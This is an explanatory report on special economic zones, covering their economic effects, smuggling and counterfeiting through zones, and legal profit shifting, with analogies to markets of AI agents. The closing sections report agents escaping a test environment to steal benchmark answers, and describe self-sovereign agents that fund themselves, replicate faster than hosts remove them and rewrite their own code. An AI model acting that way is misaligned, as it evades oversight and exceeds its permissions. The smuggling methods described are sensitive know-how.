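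Provincial zones look less effective when measured across whole cities. According to Lu and colleagues, Alder and colleagues found that these zones had no significant effect on city GDP. They did find that state-level zones helped nearby cities, and saw no sign that zones raised GDP at their neighbours' expense. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they cover different years and use different data, and because a zone can transform a few villages without much changing the output of a city with several million people.

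### The average across countries

Results vary more outside China. The meta-analysis *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?* (Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues, 2025) comb 851 estimates from 33 earlier studies, converting each into the percentage change in employment when an area gets a zone. The simple average was a gain of 24.2 percent.

That average is probably far too high because of publication bias. Small or noisy studies produce extreme results in both directions. If researchers and journals tend to drop the disappointing ones, the noisy studies that remain will mostly show large gains, and that is the pattern Limosani and colleagues found. To correct for it, they fitted a line:

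reported effect = corrected effect + *b* × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. The estimated value of *b* was about 1.27, so an estimate with a standard error of 10 percentage points would typically be about 13 points too high. The corrected effect, the line's prediction for a perfectly precise study, was 1.2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two of the alternative calculations gave about 5 percent.

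The results behind this average differ between richer and poorer countries. Limosani and colleagues estimated that a published study with sound methods would find a 10 percent gain in employment in developing countries, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For advanced economies, the estimate was 2.4 percent, again indistinguishable from zero. Zones may raise employment more where the labour market has more room to respond. But researchers in advanced economies may also have better data and use stricter methods, which tend to produce smaller estimates. After adjusting for such differences between studies, Limosani and colleagues no longer found statistically significant evidence of publication bias, so part of what looked like bias may reflect differences in method.

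Limosani and colleagues define zones broadly, discussing American and French tax schemes for distressed urban areas alongside the zones of China and Poland. Their figure for advanced economies may therefore be weak evidence about free trade zones. They also measure employment where the policy applies, so a 10 percent gain could include many jobs that moved from the next district, like the 700 in the example.

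### How far the benefits reach

The World Bank's review looked directly at surrounding areas, using 346 zones in 22 countries between 2007 and 2012. Because few zones publish reliable accounts, it estimated economic activity from satellite measurements of light at night. Most zones grew about as fast as the country around them, and the successful ones grew fastest in their early years. The sample includes only zones operating by 2007 and leaves out those that never took off, so average growth across all zones is probably slower.

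The researchers drew circles with radii of 10, 20 and 50 kilometres around each zone, excluded the zone itself, and tested whether light grew faster around the zones that were growing faster. After allowing for differences between regions, they found that an extra 10 percentage points of growth in a zone went with an extra 2.7 points in the 10-kilometre circle, 1.1 points in the 20-kilometre circle and 0.2 points in the 50-kilometre circle. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. The larger circles include the smaller ones, so these figures probably overstate the link at their outer edges.

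The review did not compare the areas around these zones with similar areas that had no zone. A new highway could have brightened both a zone and its neighbours without the zone causing its neighbours' growth. The review is better evidence that benefits fade quickly with distance than that zones produce them.

The World Bank's review also found weaker growth around zones whose tenants had to export. This is consistent with zones benefiting the surrounding area through local purchases. A factory that imports its materials and ships everything abroad has little reason to deal with the local economy except to hire workers.

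Household surveys from ten African countries show a similar local pattern. *Reassessing the Role of Special Economic Zones in Africa* (Azuelos, Boubekeur and colleagues, 2025) found that households within 10 kilometres of a zone became wealthier and had better housing and access to utilities. Both long-standing residents and migrants benefited, mostly within the zone's first decade. However, job creation was uneven, and zones did little to connect African firms to regional supply chains. Some of the improvement may have come from roads and power lines that governments built for the zones, which neighbours can use even if they sell nothing to firms inside.

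### India and the enclave problem

Economists disagree about whether India's more recent zones helped the areas around them. Alkon (2018), in *Do special economic zones induce developmental spillovers?*, compared Indian census data from 2001 and 2011. The method gives more weight to areas without zones that resemble areas with them, so that the two groups match on measured characteristics such as population, but it can't correct for unmeasured ones. According to Limosani and colleagues, Alkon found that the zones failed to promote local social and economic development.

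Alkon expects zones to help the surrounding area only if local politicians and officials gain votes or promotion from its development and have few chances to enrich themselves from the zone. Without those conditions, a zone can still profit its tenants and the officials who approve it.

Other research on India is more favourable. Limosani and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gallé and others, who found that zones increased employment in manufacturing and services while farm work declined, especially among women. This need not conflict with Alkon's result, because people can change occupation without local living standards improving much. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Chaurey of a location-based tax scheme in India, which found large increases in employment and output and no sign that firms had relocated.

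Aliu and colleagues, whose IMF note gives their own views and not necessarily the Fund's, are more pessimistic about zones in general. They conclude that many zones are enclaves with few links to the rest of the economy, and they see little evidence that zones add many jobs. They also warn that a zone's reported contribution to GDP may include profits that firms earned elsewhere and booked there for tax reasons.

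Zones can cost governments a lot of tax revenue. India's tax deductions on the export profits of zone firms cost about $3 billion in 2022, or close to 3 percent of its corporate tax revenue, according to Aliu and colleagues. Poland's tax holiday for zone firms cost $750 million in 2018, more than 6 percent of its corporate tax revenue, although several studies there found gains in employment. These figures overstate the loss if some firms would not have invested without the tax break, since those firms would have had no profits there to tax.

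Aliu and colleagues estimate that zones in a typical country produce 1 to 3 percent of GDP and that the forgone corporate tax is worth roughly 0.2 to 0.8 percent of GDP a year. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The tax figure is probably too high, because its top end is about what a 25 percent tax would raise on everything the zones produce, and part of that value goes to workers as wages rather than to taxable profit.

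Many governments may be giving up tax revenue for little return, because tax breaks rarely decide where a firm invests. When the chipmaker Intel chose Costa Rica for a large plant, the country's political stability and educated workforce mattered more than the tax exemption, according to research that Aliu and colleagues cite.

### Why China did better than most

One explanation is that Chinese zones improved on unusually bad conditions. Lu and colleagues describe weak protection of private property, scarce finance and poor infrastructure before the programme. The zones offered firms better conditions while policy elsewhere stayed much the same. A zone has less to offer in a country whose ordinary law already protects investors. This could also explain why Wang found smaller benefits in later zones, if business conditions outside had improved by then. The explanation fits less well with the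 large gains that Lu and colleagues found in zones from 2006.

Lower taxes are a simpler explanation. Lin, Xiang and Yu's *Place-based Industrial Policy and Firm Productivity* studied Chinese firms from 2000 to 2005 and found that state-level zones made their tenants more productive. It ruled out the possibility that the government had merely picked productive firms, attributed the gain mainly to lower taxes, and found little sign of agglomeration. Wang and Lu and colleagues interpret their own results as evidence of agglomeration. The disagreement matters to other governments because they can copy a tax cut much more easily than a cluster of suppliers and skilled workers.

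However, tax relief alone probably can't explain why China did better than other countries. Aliu and colleagues found that almost nine in ten zones worldwide offer some corporate tax relief, and the World Bank's review found that such relief made little difference to how fast zones grew. If tax relief were enough, many more countries would have had China's results.

Officials' incentives may explain some of the difference. Lu and colleagues note that a zone's success affected the careers of regional officials in China, which gave them a reason to make it work. Alkon thought a similar condition was missing in India. This explanation is hard to test because the two countries also differ in infrastructure, land law and much else.

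The Chinese studies compare places within China, and the boom reached all of them, so the boom alone cannot explain the results. It may still have helped zones fill up quickly. Lu and colleagues also measured results only two years after the zones opened, when we would expect the fastest growth based on the World Bank's review. Economists have studied successful zones more than failed ones, so the contrast between China's zones and an average zone elsewhere could be larger or smaller than it appears.

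The poor conditions outside the zones seem the most convincing of these explanations for the early years, when the rules inside and outside differed most. For the zones of 2006, tax relief and cheap land probably mattered more. Lu and colleagues found that capital-intensive industries gained most, as one would expect from a programme that subsidised investment.

### The trade-off for agent markets

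A sealed agent market would be an enclave with little effect, good or bad, on people outside it. Once agents buy from human firms, those firms come to depend on the orders. Suppose agents in a bounded market buy $1 million of translation a month from human firms, which hire staff and take out loans because they expect the orders to continue. If a fault in the market then freezes the agents' accounts, the orders stop, but the firms still owe wages and interest. A cap of $200,000 a month on payments to outsiders would have limited the damage, but the firms would also have lost $800,000 of business in every month when the market worked.

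## How does smuggling get through a zone's boundary?

Zones exist to let goods enter and leave legally, so a smuggler doesn't have to sneak them over the fence. The smuggler can send them through customs at the gate with false papers about their origin, value or destination.

### Ways to cheat at the gate

The WCO's rules let owners sort and repack goods inside a free zone, and counterfeiters take advantage of this. *Why Do Countries Export Fakes?* (2018), a joint report by the OECD and the European Union's Intellectual Property Office, describes how traders bring legitimate goods into a zone, repackage them in ways that infringe a trademark, and export them to a third country. They don't need a factory to do this. For example, a plain replacement brake part is legal, but it becomes a fake once someone marks it as the car manufacturer's own. An officer who inspected the part on its way into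 the zone would have found nothing wrong.

Passing goods through a zone can also hide where they were made. Suppose a country charges 40 percent duty on bicycles from one supplier country and 5 percent on bicycles from anywhere else. A trader sends a $100 bicycle from the high-duty supplier through a zone in a third country, changes its labels and certificate of origin there, and saves $35. The importing country loses that money, but the zone's host government loses nothing and may earn fees from the traffic, so the officials best placed to catch the fraud have little reason to look for it.

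A trader can understate the value of its goods by using its right to sell them inside the zone. It might sell the $100 machine part from the earlier example to a sister company for $60, which then shows customs the invoice when it imports the part. Because the sale really took place, customs has to prove that the price was artificial, which is harder than spotting a forged document.

Duty-free goods can also end up in the home market if a firm records a false reason for their absence from its stock. A garment factory might report that it wastes 10 percent of its duty-free cloth when it wastes 4 percent. It can sell 60 of every 1,000 rolls to local tailors, and its books still balance. Shoppers can do something similar on a smaller scale by using their personal duty-free allowances to buy goods for somebody else to resell.

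### When smuggling pays

The earlier calculation for undeclared parts left out what it costs to cheat. With those costs included, smuggling pays on average when

*D* > *p* × *P* + *C*

where *D* is the duty saved, *p* is the chance that customs catches the shipment, *P* is the penalty, and *C* is the smuggler's other costs, such as false papers and extra storage. Take the container of 10,000 machine parts on which a smuggler saves $200,000. Suppose the other costs are $50,000. If customs catches the shipment, the smuggler loses $2 million, made up of the goods ($1 million), the unpaid duty ($200,000) and a fine ($800,000).

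| Chance that customs catches the container | Expected penalty | Other costs | Average gain from smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 7.5% | $150,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | +$50,000 |
| 2% | $40,000 | $50,000 | +$110,000 |

The chance of detection depends on how many containers customs opens and how often officers notice the fraud in those they open. If customs opens 15 percent of containers and officers notice half the frauds, it catches 7.5 percent of fraudulent containers and the smuggler breaks even on average. If it opens only 10 percent, to speed up trade, it catches 5 percent and the smuggler makes an average of $50,000 per container. Smuggling could grow by much more than inspections fell, because every trader in a similar position now has a reason to start.

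The duty rate matters as much as the inspections. At a duty of 5 percent, the smuggler would save $50,000, just enough to cover the other costs, so customs could deter smuggling without opening any containers. At 40 percent, the smuggler would save $400,000. The penalty would also rise, to $2.2 million, because it includes the unpaid duty, but customs would still have to catch about 16 percent of the containers to make smuggling unprofitable.

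Real smugglers don't know *p* exactly, and some will fear prison more than an average suggests. Counterfeiters usually gain more from the price a famous brand fetches than from evading the duty, so lowering the tariff would do little to discourage them.

### More zones, more counterfeits

Economists have tried harder to measure counterfeits than any other form of illicit trade through zones. OECD/EUIPO use an estimate that fakes made up about 2.5 percent of world trade in 2013, or $461 billion. In 2018 the two organisations published *Trade in Counterfeit Goods and Free Trade Zones*, a statistical study of how zones contribute to this trade. Until then the evidence had been expert opinion and anecdotes, according to EUIPO's chief economist, who presented the results in *Trade in Counterfeit Goods And Free Trade Zones* (Wajsman, 2018).

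The study drew on half a million customs seizures, as Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods* reports. The organisations had already used seizure data to estimate the value of fakes that each country exported from 2011 to 2013. They compared those estimates with a separate database of zones compiled by researchers at Université Paris-Dauphine. In simplified form, the model was:

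ln(*fakes*) = *a* + *b* × *zones* + *c* × *controls* + *year effect* + *error*

The study measured zones by their number in each country, the number of firms in them or the number of people they employed. Its controls included the country's total exports, income per person, level of corruption and bureaucratic procedures. The year effect controls for anything that changed for all countries at once, such as a rise in world trade.

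Wajsman reports that each additional zone was associated with a 5.9 percent increase in the value of a country's fake exports. A 1 percent increase in the number of firms in zones was associated with a 0.29 percent increase in that value, and a 1 percent increase in zone employment with a 0.21 percent increase. Doubling the number of firms would therefore be associated with an increase of about 22 percent, and doubling employment with about 16 percent.

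### Do zones cause the trade in fakes?

Wajsman concludes that zones have become a useful tool for counterfeiters. The model can't establish this, because it compares countries with many zones to countries with few. The difference-in-differences studies of Chinese zones compared outcomes before and after a zone opened, but this model couldn't, because its zone counts don't change over the three years.

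Trading hubs might simply have many zones and many fakes. Controlling for total exports partly solves this problem, since a country that exports more of everything will also tend to export more fakes. But one of two countries with equal exports might still have a busy transit port or many small workshops, and either could attract counterfeiters and also lead the government to open zones.

The follow-up report, *Why Do Countries Export Fakes?*, dealt with this objection more thoroughly. It covered 164 economies and looked at fakes as a share of each economy's exports, so a hub would not score highly just because it traded a lot. Its model also took account of corruption, protection of intellectual property, labour costs and the quality of ports and customs. With those factors included, the model predicts that fakes make up 1.2 percent of exports in an economy with no zones and 2.2 percent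 in one with 20.

The follow-up finds a weaker link than the first study. An increase of 5.9 percent for every zone would compound to more than three times as many fakes after 20 zones, whereas the follow-up predicts a little less than twice the share. The two measures differ, so this comparison is only approximate. The follow-up also doesn't independently confirm the first study, because both use the same estimates of fakes from 2011 to 2013. Those estimates depend on what customs finds, and officers who already distrust goods from a particular country will open more of its parcels and find more fakes.

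Both studies also leave out the zones where one would most expect traders to relabel goods in transit. The database counts only zones where firms process imported materials for export and get tariff exemptions. It excludes free ports and transit zones, so the results are mostly about export processing zones, despite the studies' titles. The link could be stronger for warehouse zones, but these figures don't measure it.

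OECD/EUIPO also found that an extra zone noticeably raises the share of fakes in exports where bribery is common and barely raises it where bribery never occurs. Corruption may well make zones worse, but this result is weak support for that, because the type of model used, a logistic regression, tends to produce this pattern by itself. The model predicts that fakes make up 3.5 percent of exports where bribes are very common and 0.7 percent where they never occur. If an extra zone raised each share by 3 percent of its previous level, it would add about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

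The same caution applies to the findings on customs procedures. Faster and simpler clearance was associated with a larger share of fakes in economies where bribes are common, but had almost no association with it where bribes never occur. Of the logistics measures, the ability to trace shipments was most strongly linked to the share of fakes. The predicted share was 7.5 percent in economies with the worst tracing and 0.5 percent in those with the best.

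Zones probably cause some of the trade in fakes. The link remained after fairly extensive controls, and a place with good transport and few checks is obviously useful to a counterfeiter. But the 5.9 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen if a particular government opened one more zone. These studies also don't measure duty evasion or the sale of duty-free goods in the home market. The best-documented examples of those come from individual places.

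### Hainan's cars

Hainan, a large island off China's south coast, did not formally become a special economic zone until 1988, but by 1984 the central government had already given it lower import duties and wide freedom to import. Beijing rationed the foreign exchange that local authorities needed to buy goods abroad. Between January 1984 and March 1985, Hainan imported vehicles worth $1.5 billion, about 43 times its original foreign exchange quota.

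Most of the profit came from resale. Racketeers bought foreign cars and home appliances at the island's reduced duties and sold them on the mainland, where such goods were scarce and expensive. One allegation at the time put the number of cars at more than 89,000. The goods had come through the port openly, and the abuse was reselling them to mainland buyers, who were never meant to benefit from the reduced duties.

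Officials on the island took part in the abuse, so more inspectors under their command would probably not have stopped it. *Relations between Hong Kong and China*, a British government file from 1987, records that the head of Hainan's regional government, Lei Yu, was dismissed over the affair. Beijing could therefore still correct the abuse, but it acted late. In the first half of 1985, Hainan and the special economic zones accounted for $1.4 billion of China's $6.41 billion trade deficit, more than a fifth.

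### Xiamen's officials

In the late 1990s, a businessman named Lai Changxing ran a huge smuggling operation in the port city of Xiamen, one of China's first special economic zones, and bribed officials to protect it. Time reported during the crackdown that Lai and a Xiamen vice mayor had fled abroad. Canada later returned Lai to China, where a court sentenced him to life in prison in 2012 for smuggling and bribery.

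A bribe adds to a smuggler's costs but can reduce the chance of detection to almost nothing. In the earlier example of the container of machine parts, smuggling loses $50,000 on average if customs catches one container in ten. A smuggler who could buy safe passage would still profit after paying any bribe below $150,000, and might need to pay only a few people to protect hundreds of containers. Raising the fine makes safe passage more valuable, so it can lead smugglers to offer larger bribes instead of deterring them.

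The Xiamen case is weaker evidence about zones than the Hainan case, because corrupt officers can let smuggled goods through any port, whether or not it is in a zone. But it does show that a boundary is weak when it depends on one set of officials. A second check by officials who report to a different authority would force the smuggler to bribe both groups.

### Hainan's two customs lines

On 18 December 2025 China introduced a new customs regime for the whole of Hainan. Xinhua's *Hainan FTP sees zero-tariff imports surge 120 pct* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes the regime's two boundaries. The "first line" runs between the island and foreign countries, where customs controls are light. The "second line" runs between the island and the mainland, where goods face standard customs rules. A factory in Hainan can thus import a foreign machine easily and duty-free, but a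 trader who ships the machine on to Guangdong, on the mainland, has to take it through standard customs.

The gap between the two sides grew considerably on the day the regime began, when the zero-tariff list went from 1,900 items to more than 6,600, or from 21 to 74 percent of all product categories, according to MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry. By 31 July 2026, companies had imported zero-tariff goods worth 3.62 billion yuan (about $530 million) and saved 598 million yuan in duty and tax, according to the Hainan Daily report *海南晒出封关以来“成绩单”“零关税”进口货物36.24亿元* (王 and 曹, 2026). The average saving was about 16.5 yuan per 100 yuan of goods, which gives a rough idea of what a smuggler could gain by getting them to the mainland unrecorded, though the gain on any particular product could be much larger or smaller.

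A company can sell goods across the second line to the mainland tariff-free if processing on the island adds at least 30 percent to the value of the imported materials. 王 and 曹 put these sales at 759 million yuan by the end of July, with 44.6 million yuan of tariffs saved, or about 6 yuan per 100 yuan of sales. A company that adds only 27 percent can still qualify by overstating its processing costs or understating what it paid for materials. Customs now also lets companies add up the value from successive stages of processing on the island, so an officer may have to examine several firms' accounts to check one product.

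The volume of traffic limits how strict the second line can be. In its first month, passengers crossed it 5.94 million times and vehicles 459,900 times, according to *海南封关首月*, a report by the state broadcaster (董 and 叶, 2026). That is nearly 15,000 vehicles a day, counting both directions. Customs has also cut more than 60 percent of the items that traders must declare when goods leave the island. This saves honest firms time but leaves officers with less information to compare with the goods.

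Customs concentrates its inspections on the traders it trusts least. 海口网's *海南自贸港全岛封关运作实现高质量开局 政策红利加速释放 市场活力竞相迸发* (2026), a local account of an official briefing in June, reports that more than 100,000 trading firms now have a credit classification and that low-risk goods clear within seconds. This approach can raise the chance of catching a smuggler without more inspections, if customs classifies firms correctly. A smuggler's best response is to buy a company with a good record, or to build a good record with honest shipments first.

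Shoppers are a separate problem because they can legally carry duty-free goods to the mainland. Duty-free shops for people leaving Hainan sold 20.3 billion yuan of goods between the start of the regime and 31 May, more than seven times the value of zero-tariff imports in the same period. Each shopper has an allowance, and organisers pay people to use theirs on goods for resale. Officials at the June briefing said they regularly act against this.

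*免税品类扩容、放宽限制!海南离岛免税半年购物超222亿* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes one of the controls, in which customs gives each duty-free item its own code and tracks it from the sale to the buyer's departure. The code helps to confirm that the person who bought a watch also took it off the island. The watch is harder to trace after that, unless it is found on sale on the mainland with its code intact.

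Since February 2026, a finance ministry notice, 财政部's *关于海南自由贸易港岛内居民消费的进境商品“零关税”政策的通知* (2026), has also allowed each resident to buy up to 10,000 yuan of listed foreign goods a year at designated shops, free of duty and tax. The limit keeps any one person's abuse small, but an organiser who recruited 500 residents could still collect 5 million yuan of goods a year, and each purchase would look normal on its own.

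### What the 2026 figures show

Officials report that the second line is working so far. At the briefings in January and June, they said there had been no systemic smuggling risk. That could be true even if there were a good deal of ordinary smuggling, and the published accounts don't include the number of cases. These officials are also responsible for making the port a success.

Individual seizures don't settle whether goods leak to the mainland. In June, 中国新闻网's *海口海关查获进境旅客携带珍珠958粒* (2026) reported that officers at Haikou airport had stopped a passenger who took the nothing-to-declare channel with 958 pearls worth 152,500 yuan. The passenger had arrived from abroad, so the seizure was made at the first line and has no bearing on that question.

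*深圳海关三年查获走私行为立案1.9万余起* (王, 2026), published by Xinhua in September, reported that Shenzhen's customs service opened more than 1,800 criminal cases and 19,000 cases of lesser smuggling over three years. These numbers can't serve as a benchmark for Hainan, because Shenzhen borders Hong Kong and handles far more trade. Case counts are also ambiguous anywhere, because they rise both when smuggling increases and when customs gets better at catching it. Random inspections at Hainan's second line would be more informative, because the share of violations among unflagged shipments would give an estimate of how much gets through.

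Hainan is better protected than it was in 1984. Goods can reach the mainland only by sea or air, and mainland-bound traffic now goes through ten designated ports with standard customs rules. But the regime is less than a year old, and the earlier racket in cars took more than a year to reach its full size. The zero-tariff list has also only recently become long enough to offer smugglers much choice.

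### The same pressure on agents

In a bounded agent economy, principals would be most tempted to cheat at the conversion points, and the temptation would grow with the gap between the rules inside and outside. To get the $80 from the medical research credits in the earlier example, a principal could label an ordinary job as research, much as a trader falsifies a certificate of origin. It could also resell the computing to someone who doesn't qualify. If outsiders would pay only $5 for the computing, hardly anyone would bother. A limit on how much each user may convert would encourage principals to spread their trade over many accounts, as Hainan's organisers do with shoppers. Creating another agent, however, costs far less than recruiting another resident. If the operator checked fewer conversions to speed up the market, all of these schemes would become more profitable.

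## How do firms use zones to avoid rules without breaking the law?

A firm can avoid tax through a company in a zone and still tell the truth on every form, unlike a smuggler, who lies about what goods are or where they are going. The zone company exists, its contracts are genuine and its accounts are accurate. But the government gave up the tax to attract new business, and the firm has brought none. The scheme becomes illegal evasion if the firm invents a transaction or hides who owns the company, so the difference between legal avoidance and evasion can be small.

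### How to move a profit without moving a business

Suppose a furniture maker earns $40 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 25 percent, and the country has a zone with no profit tax. The firm sets up a subsidiary in the zone, transfers its brand name to the subsidiary, and then pays it $10 million a year to use the name. The payment counts as a business expense, so the firm's taxable profit outside the zone falls by $10 million, and the subsidiary's untaxed profit rises by the same amount. The group saves $2.5 million a year in tax without changing its factories, staff or customers. Even if the subsidiary costs $200,000 a year to run, the group is $2.3 million better off.

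Economists call this profit shifting. Most countries try to limit it by requiring related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed on. That works fairly well for timber, which has a market price. But nobody else rents this brand name, so an expert might defend any fee from $4 million to $10 million, and the firm will choose $10 million. Aliu and colleagues warn that zones create the same pricing problems as trade between countries, even though both companies are under one country's law. But the tax office has the power to examine both companies' accounts, which it might not have if the subsidiary were abroad.

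A firm can also book income in the zone for work done elsewhere. Suppose an engineering consultancy employs 50 people in the capital and opens a two-person company in the zone. The zone company signs a $3 million contract with a client and hires the consultancy to do the work. The work costs the consultancy $2 million, and the zone company pays it that plus 5 percent, or $2.1 million. The consultancy has a taxable profit of $100,000, and the other $900,000 stays in the zone, less the cost of the small office there.

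Round-tripping lets local investors claim tax breaks meant for foreigners. For example, a local investor sends $5 million to a company it owns abroad, and that company invests the money in the zone. If eligibility depends only on where the investing company is registered, the investor gets the tax break. The $5 million also counts as foreign investment in official statistics, although it came from the host country. Some of the extra foreign investment that Wang found in Chinese zones could have been round-tripped, since mainland firms have long sent money through Hong Kong and back.

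An even simpler method is re-registration, in which the owner of an existing business forms a new company in the zone and transfers the contracts and staff to it. The zone operator can report a new firm, and the owner may qualify for a tax holiday, a period of years without profit tax. If the tax holiday runs out, the owner can form another company and start a new one, unless the law treats the successor as the same business.

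A zone company can even help its owner avoid tax on the sale of an asset that can't leave the country. Aliu and colleagues describe a zone subsidiary that holds a mining licence, which its foreign parent can sell indirectly through a deal between companies abroad. The host country has a good claim to tax the gain because the mine is there. But if the subsidiary has a tax holiday, the government may have no legal way to collect unless its law taxes capital gains separately from profits.

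### What governments get for their tax breaks

About 64 percent of zones exempt all their firms from profit tax for at least some years, according to Aliu and colleagues. Another 24 percent exempt some firms fully and give the rest partial relief. Of the countries that offer full exemptions, 11 make them permanent and 27 limit them to between 2 and 20 years.

Intel chose Costa Rica mostly for reasons other than tax. This fits a wider pattern, in which tax seems to matter mainly when an investor is choosing between places that are otherwise about equally good. A 2012 study of tax holidays in general by Klemm and Van Parys, cited by Aliu and colleagues, found that they drew foreign investment to Latin America and the Caribbean but not to Africa. The World Bank's review found that tax breaks brought investment to zones only in more advanced economies, and that generous ones did not make up for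 a bad location or poor facilities.

Tax rates should affect where firms report profits much more than where they build factories. A factory needs a port, electricity and skilled workers, which a lower tax rate doesn't supply, while a company set up to own a brand name needs only an address. So a tax exemption may attract little of the investment a government wants and still attract a lot of profit that firms earned elsewhere.

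This also makes the cost hard to measure, because official estimates of forgone revenue, like those for India and Poland, usually don't separate shifted profits from the profits of new factories. An estimate for Russia is doubtful for a different reason. Aliu and colleagues report that zone-related tax breaks there cost $74 billion in 2021, or 4 percent of GDP. By their own estimate, that is more than everything zones produce in a typical country, so the Russian figure probably covers much more than ordinary zones.

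Aliu and colleagues recommend tying any tax break to what a firm spends instead of what it earns. For example, a government could let a firm deduct the full price of a machine from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. A firm that builds a workshop in the zone would benefit, but the furniture maker's subsidiary has bought no machines, so it would owe tax on its $10 million.

### Real-activity tests and the 15 percent minimum

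About 70 percent of the countries with full exemptions require zone firms to meet conditions such as a minimum investment, number of jobs or level of exports. These conditions rule out letterbox companies, which have an address in the zone but no activity there. But a fixed minimum is cheap to meet when the tax saving is large. If the furniture maker's subsidiary had to employ ten people at $30,000 each, it would spend $300,000 a year to save $2.5 million. Capping the exempt profit in proportion to a firm's staff and equipment in the zone would restrict profit shifting more.

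The global minimum tax, which many countries have agreed to apply, comes closer to that. It requires large multinationals to pay an effective rate of at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. If a group pays less in one country, other governments may charge the difference as a "top-up" tax. Before calculating this tax, the rules exclude some profit based on the group's payroll and physical assets in the country. If the exclusion were 5 percent, a subsidiary with $10 million in wages and equipment could exclude $500,000 of profit, while one that only owned a brand name could exclude almost nothing.

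The tax depends on a group's average tax rate in each country, so it can miss profit shifting between a zone and the rest of the same country. The table shows the tax applied to the furniture maker, assuming that the firm belongs to a large multinational and that its zone subsidiary has negligible staff and equipment.

| Profit the firm shifts | Tax at 25% | Top-up tax | Total tax | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
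| None | $10.0m | $0 | $10.0m | $0 |
| $10m to a zone abroad | $7.5m | $1.5m | $9.0m | $1.0m |
| $10m to a zone at home | $7.5m | $0 | $7.5m | $2.5m |
| $20m to a zone at home | $5.0m | $1.0m | $6.0m | $4.0m |

When the firm shifts $10 million to a domestic zone, it pays $7.5 million on a national profit of $40 million, an average of 18.75 percent. It owes no top-up until it shifts more than $16 million. The minimum tax therefore cuts the gain from using a foreign zone by more than half but does not reduce the gain from moderate use of a domestic one.

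The main change for host governments is that a zero rate may no longer benefit the firm. If a large multinational pays no tax in the zone and another country charges the top-up, the host government has in effect given that revenue to the other country. Aliu and colleagues expect profit tax holidays to lose much of their appeal, and governments to compete more on infrastructure and on tax breaks for spending. This is still mostly a forecast. Smaller firms are exempt, and a 2026 agreement effectively exempted the United States by accepting its minimum tax as equivalent. The agreement also treated some tax breaks for production more favorably, up to a cap based on local payroll and assets.

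Firms can also use zones to avoid rules other than tax. Aliu and colleagues note that foreign companies may value a zone because it shields them from domestic regulation, and that exempting fuel from excise duty in a zone may attract polluting work from other countries. A minimum tax rate does not stop firms from using zones for either purpose.

### Agents registered in one place and active everywhere

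An operator could choose where to register its AI agent much as the furniture maker chose an address for its brand name. Suppose one country requires a $1 million deposit and a named manager before an agent may trade, and another requires a $1,000 deposit and an email address. The operator registers in the lenient country, and the agent starts selling to customers in the strict one the same day. The strict country's consumer law may still apply to those sales, as it does to sales by foreign companies. But if the agent causes $500,000 of damage, the victims may be able to claim only the $1,000 deposit and may not find anyone to question.

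In their 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson and a co-author expect that countries could set different capital requirements and count assets differently, so an agent's place of registration would affect how risky it is to deal with. A customer who knows this can refuse to deal with the agent or demand better terms, but a stranger whose bank account the agent drains by mistake had no chance to do either.

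Tests of real activity would need a new basis for agents, because they use staff and premises to show that a factory is really in a zone, and software needs neither. In the example, the victims lack a responsible person and enough money to compensate them, so a test for agents would have to check for both. The top-up tax may be easier to adapt. The strict country could require an agent from the lenient register to deposit the missing $999,000 before trading there, which would remove most of the gain from registering elsewhere. The country would have to know that it was dealing with an agent and where the agent came from.

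### Agents with nobody behind them

Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when there is no practical way to trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold accountable. The essay contrasts such agents with the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had built and was running them, so Hugging Face would have known whom to sue.

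An agent can become untethered in several ways. Someone may release it on purpose, or its owner may die or disappear. Its creator may live in a country beyond the reach of foreign courts, such as North Korea. An agent may also delegate to other agents in a chain so long that nobody can trace the last one to whoever started the chain. An agent under a shell company most resembles the zone case. Its operator may have followed every registration rule, and the company has a registered owner and proper papers, but it has no money and there is no one worth suing.

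Blame is harder to assign when ordinary users run agents. Pearson points to OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone run an agent on their own computer. Thousands of people have set up such agents with much the same settings, so if one agent does serious harm, its owner may have been no more careless than the others.

Losing its owner would stop many agents quite soon, because nobody would pay for their computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine agents that could pay for it themselves. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence:

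- At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and can end the agent by shutting down the process.
- At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but its hosting provider can still shut it down.
- At level 3, it rents other servers and copies itself to them.
- At level 4, it also changes its own methods and code as conditions change.

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, including computing, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent with that income and that running cost would spend $168 a week, leaving $32 for every other cost. An agent reaches level 3 when it starts new copies faster than others can remove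 them. If hosting companies shut down five copies a day and the agent starts six, it will persist even though each copy is easy to stop.

Nobody had built a fully self-sovereign agent when Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026. Existing attempts mostly relied on a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty cryptocurrencies, and agents still made errors that accumulated over long tasks. Models have since become more reliable, so those errors are now less of an obstacle.

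Developers could have a financial motive to build such agents. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy keeps its own digital wallet and sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. The developer would collect income from agents it no longer directs and might deny responsibility for them, much like the owner of a shell company. Tracing the payments might also be the best way to find the developer.

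Qu and colleagues expect rules based on a location or a legal entity to work less well on self-sovereign agents, because these agents could move between hosting companies and countries and pay in cryptocurrency. But Pearson notes that agents need computing, hardware and energy, which people sell mostly for ordinary money and through channels that the law can reach. An agent could still pay a person to open a bank account for it. Its money would then enter the human economy under a human name, as round-tripped money enters a zone under a foreign one.

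### Does legal status help?

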